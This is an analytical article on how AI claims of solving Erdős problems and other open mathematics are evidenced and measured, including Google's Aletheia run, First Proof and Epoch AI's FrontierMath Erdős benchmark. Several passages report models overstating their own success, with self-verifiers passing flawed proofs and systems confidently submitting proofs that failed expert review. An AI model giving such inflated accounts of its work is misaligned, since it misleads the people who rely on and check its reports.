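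A stronger result came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof shows that the model was able to produce such a result, but not how many other problems it had failed to solve.

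### Five faults in the evidence

In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) observed that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists four faults in this evidence that Tao identified and adds a fifth.

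The first is that people announce successes but not failures, a bias that Tao (2026) had warned about in a January post. The unit distance proof is an example. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which leaves out how many the model failed to solve.

Companies also often leave out the cost. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many times it had spent $2,000 without finding a solution. If one attempt in 20 had succeeded, each success would have cost up to $40,000, including the failed attempts.

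The third fault is human guidance. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to misleadingly present the problem as easier. This trick supplies no mathematical ideas, and it suggests that the results of a plain request would have understated what the model could do. Other users may have supplied ideas as well as encouragement, but nobody can check this unless they publish their prompts.

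The fourth is existing literature. A model may reproduce a published solution from its training data or combine known methods in a way that counts as legitimate research, and experts can find it hard to say where a proof falls between the two. Feng and colleagues describe a solution to Problem 397 that two AI efforts had found separately. The problem turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

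Adamczewski (Epoch AI) and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared models on the same problems. Announcements therefore couldn't show when AI first became able to prove such results, or which models could.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a language model to review mathematics preprints posted between March and August 2026. In papers that disclosed substantial use of AI, the review found 717 records of named open problems and labelled 71% of them fully resolved, based on the authors' own descriptions. By the selection formula, a true success rate of 2% would produce a similar figure if successes were about 120 times as likely as failures to reach a paper. This calculation is only an illustration, because people did some of the work in these papers and the problems were not a fixed set.

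### Three early lists of attempts

By the middle of 2026, three projects had reported how many Erdős problems or statements they had tried.

| Project | What the AI attempted | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Public database, January 2026 | Open Erdős problems | 1–2% |
| Google's Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 problems marked open | 13 problems addressed |
| Google DeepMind's formal search, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 statements resolved |

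Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven created the database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, to document failures as well as successes. Most of its early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. According to the site, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have solved the problem, so counting "solved" entries would measure self-reports. Reviewers can add their own labels, such as "incorrect", "known" for a result already in print, or "technicality" for an answer that fits the wording but misses the intended question.

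Tao put the true success rate at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, even that would mean at least six to twelve solutions, which he considered impressive. However, the problems solved were overwhelmingly among the easier ones, and he saw no sign that a typical Erdős problem was within reach of the models of January 2026.

#### Google's run over 700 problems

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, every Erdős problem then marked open. The team relied on Aletheia's verifier to check its answers because experts couldn't have read 700 attempted proofs.

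| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that came back as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, in full or in part | 5 |

Fifty answers were technically correct but mathematically meaningless. Some problem statements contained mistakes, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing, which made them too easy. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one, because the team hadn't given it the website's conventions.

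Eight of the 13 useful answers were to already-solved problems. Aletheia identified the published solution in five cases, and in the other three it produced a solution that people later found in the literature. Feng and colleagues saw no sign in the reasoning logs that Aletheia had copied these three solutions directly, but it may have absorbed them during training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

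Only two of the five apparently new answers resolved a whole problem. The team had once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as its members and outside experts searched the literature. Quanta Magazine later described the project as solving four problems and finding old solutions to nine. Feng and colleagues think that none of the five answers would merit a research paper by itself, and that the right expert could easily have found any of them.

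#### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

The apparent match between Tao's estimate and the 1.9% obtained by dividing 13 by 700 depends on counting eight problems that were not really open. Counting only the apparently new answers gives 0.7%, and counting only complete solutions gives 0.3%. The 700 is also an unreliable denominator, because it includes an unknown number of other problems that were already solved or that the website stated wrongly.

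The numerator may also be too small. Mathematicians did not grade the 488 responses that did not pass Aletheia's own check. That check works much like a self-report, and it clearly overstated Aletheia's success, because 137 of the 200 passing answers that people could grade were fundamentally flawed. But it may also have rejected some correct answers, and so understated Aletheia's ability on those problems. The first human reviewers may have rejected correct answers too, because most were not specialists and they had to work quickly.

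The share of problems correctly addressed would be 1.9% if every ungraded or ambiguous answer were counted as a failure, and 73% if every one were counted as a success. The true figure is surely near the bottom of that range, but a small check would have provided evidence for this. If experts had graded a random 100 of the 488 answers and found them all wrong, they could have concluded that probably no more than about 3% of the 488, or 15 answers, were right.

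Feng and colleagues also report that 13 of the 200 graded answers, or 6.5%, were useful. This rate measures the reading required of experts, who had to go through about 15 answers for each useful one. That matters to anyone planning to use such a system, because an expert can take a long time to reject a wrong proof.

#### The search over 353 formal statements

A separate Google DeepMind team had its agent write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The team announced that the agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem.

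Adamczewski and Bloom show that the nine were formal statements from seven problems, rather than nine whole problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Whether it had resolved a fifth depended on the meaning of "density". It had settled two of the three parts of the sixth, and only a variant of the seventh. The rate of 2.5% (nine out of 353) is per statement, and a problem with several parts or variants could contribute several statements.

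The 353 were the statements that contributors to an open-source library had already translated into Lean. The team didn't choose them for their importance. If the agent spent $300 on each, the whole search cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved.

### First Proof

An AI's failure on an open problem can be hard to interpret, because the problem may be beyond any current method. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so each problem has a known solution that no model can have read.

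In February 2026, the project's organisers tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and other models on the first ten problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. Anyone relying on the models' own verdicts would have overestimated their success fivefold.

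OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same ten problems and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The company first thought that six were probably correct, but within days it decided that one was wrong, leaving five. Although the number of problems was clear this time, it was unclear how much help the model had received. Human experts had worked alongside it during the week, while the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from AI. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

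*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the organisers ran all the second-round tests themselves. Four AI systems produced 39 submissions on ten new problems, and 30 experts assessed them without knowing who or what had written them. Seven problems received at least one passing grade. That total combines all four systems, so any single system may have solved fewer. The increase from two to seven also doesn't measure the models' progress alone, because the problems and the grading changed too.

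### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a fixed list of Erdős problems for testing AI models. Adamczewski and Bloom designed it to deal with all five faults. They give every model the same problems and no human help, and they report every result under a published budget. All the problems are open, so a model can't recite a known solution, though a successful proof may still contain no new idea.

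Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 problems, from the 652 that were open. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal. As he says, the choice reflects his own taste, and seven of the problems are about a single topic, Sidon sets.

The choice also makes the list harder than the collections that earlier projects used. It leaves out the important problems that AI had already solved, including the unit distance problem. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre by August 2026. A score on the list therefore measures success on the problems left after people had tried AI on many Erdős problems.

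Each system got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checked that the proof was valid, addressed the exact statement required and added no assumptions.

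A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's disproof of Problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, cost $218, and its proof of Problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, cost $247. If every attempt had used its full $300, each success would have cost about $10,000, including failures.

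A pricing problem slightly complicates the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the model's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved Problem 1, but the researchers left this result out of the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit. When Astra had spent $300, its budget display showed only about $160. With an accurate display, it might have worked differently and perhaps solved more problems within the limit.

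The scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the others. A system that fails 68 independent attempts could still have an average success rate of about 4%, higher than Astra's 3%. Repeated attempts make the difference much clearer.

#### Conjectures still open after further attempts

Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different set-up. Adamczewski and Bloom report these separately and don't count them towards the benchmark score. The table includes the attempts from the benchmark run.

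| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten successes on Problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and the other four systems had all failed on both problems. Astra could therefore solve these two in the strong sense of "can", at least under similar conditions. For Problems 548 and 571, the record supports only the weak sense, since one success in three attempts is compatible with almost any success rate.

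Some of these results were important. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, may have been the oldest open Erdős problem. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree-shaped network of a given size. Bloom calls Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

With these attempts included, 63 conjectures remained open, compared with the 66 that Astra had failed to resolve under the benchmark's rules. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five conjectures, while the benchmark run cost about $20,000.

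Of the 63 still open, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. This is good evidence that Astra rarely solves problems like these under the conditions Epoch AI used. It is much weaker evidence about any one conjecture, because a system that succeeds in 60% of attempts will still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

#### How formal proof can understate ability

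A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Some arguments are laborious to translate, and others rely on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's mathematical library. The model must prove those results too, which can be more work than the original argument. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

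The benchmark also gives no credit for partial progress that mathematicians would value. If a model showed that a conjecture implied a famous unsolved one, experts might accept this as the best available answer for now, but the model would score zero. First Proof's human referees can recognise a good argument with a small gap, though their judgements are more subjective and they have to repeat the work for every new system.

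Formal checking protects against the opposite error, because a persuasive but invalid proof cannot pass. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks can't show that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, or that the result is new. Bloom therefore selected or reviewed the formal statements himself.

### Results since September 2026

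AI has since proved far more famous results. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI can therefore solve major open problems, and a 3% score on a list of Erdős problems is not evidence otherwise. The list measures how often a particular system succeeds, at what cost and on which problems.

The Navier–Stokes effort and FrontierMath Erdős ran under very different conditions. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that the Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Each attempt in FrontierMath Erdős had a budget of $300 and used a model that was already public or about to be.

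On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 groups of results from the same internal model. This release avoided some of the faults in earlier announcements. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises statistics on the problems attempted and says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the company said most results came from one agent answering one prompt, which leaves less room for human guidance.

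The model had received about 4,000 problems. The 372 groups equal 9% of that number, but this isn't the share of problems solved, because a group can contain several related proofs and some contain progress rather than a full solution. The average computing time also covers only the results, not the problems the model failed to solve. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

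The release also settled many of the conjectures on Bloom's list. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 12 more than Astra had solved across all its attempts. Epoch AI doesn't add outside solutions to any model's score, because the solvers may have used different budgets and methods. These solutions also affect later tests, since they could be in the training data of a model trained after October. To compare such a model fairly with Astra, researchers will have to drop the conjectures that were solved before its training data ended.

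OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). With that list, outsiders could calculate success rates by field and difficulty, and test other models on the problems OpenAI's model failed to solve.
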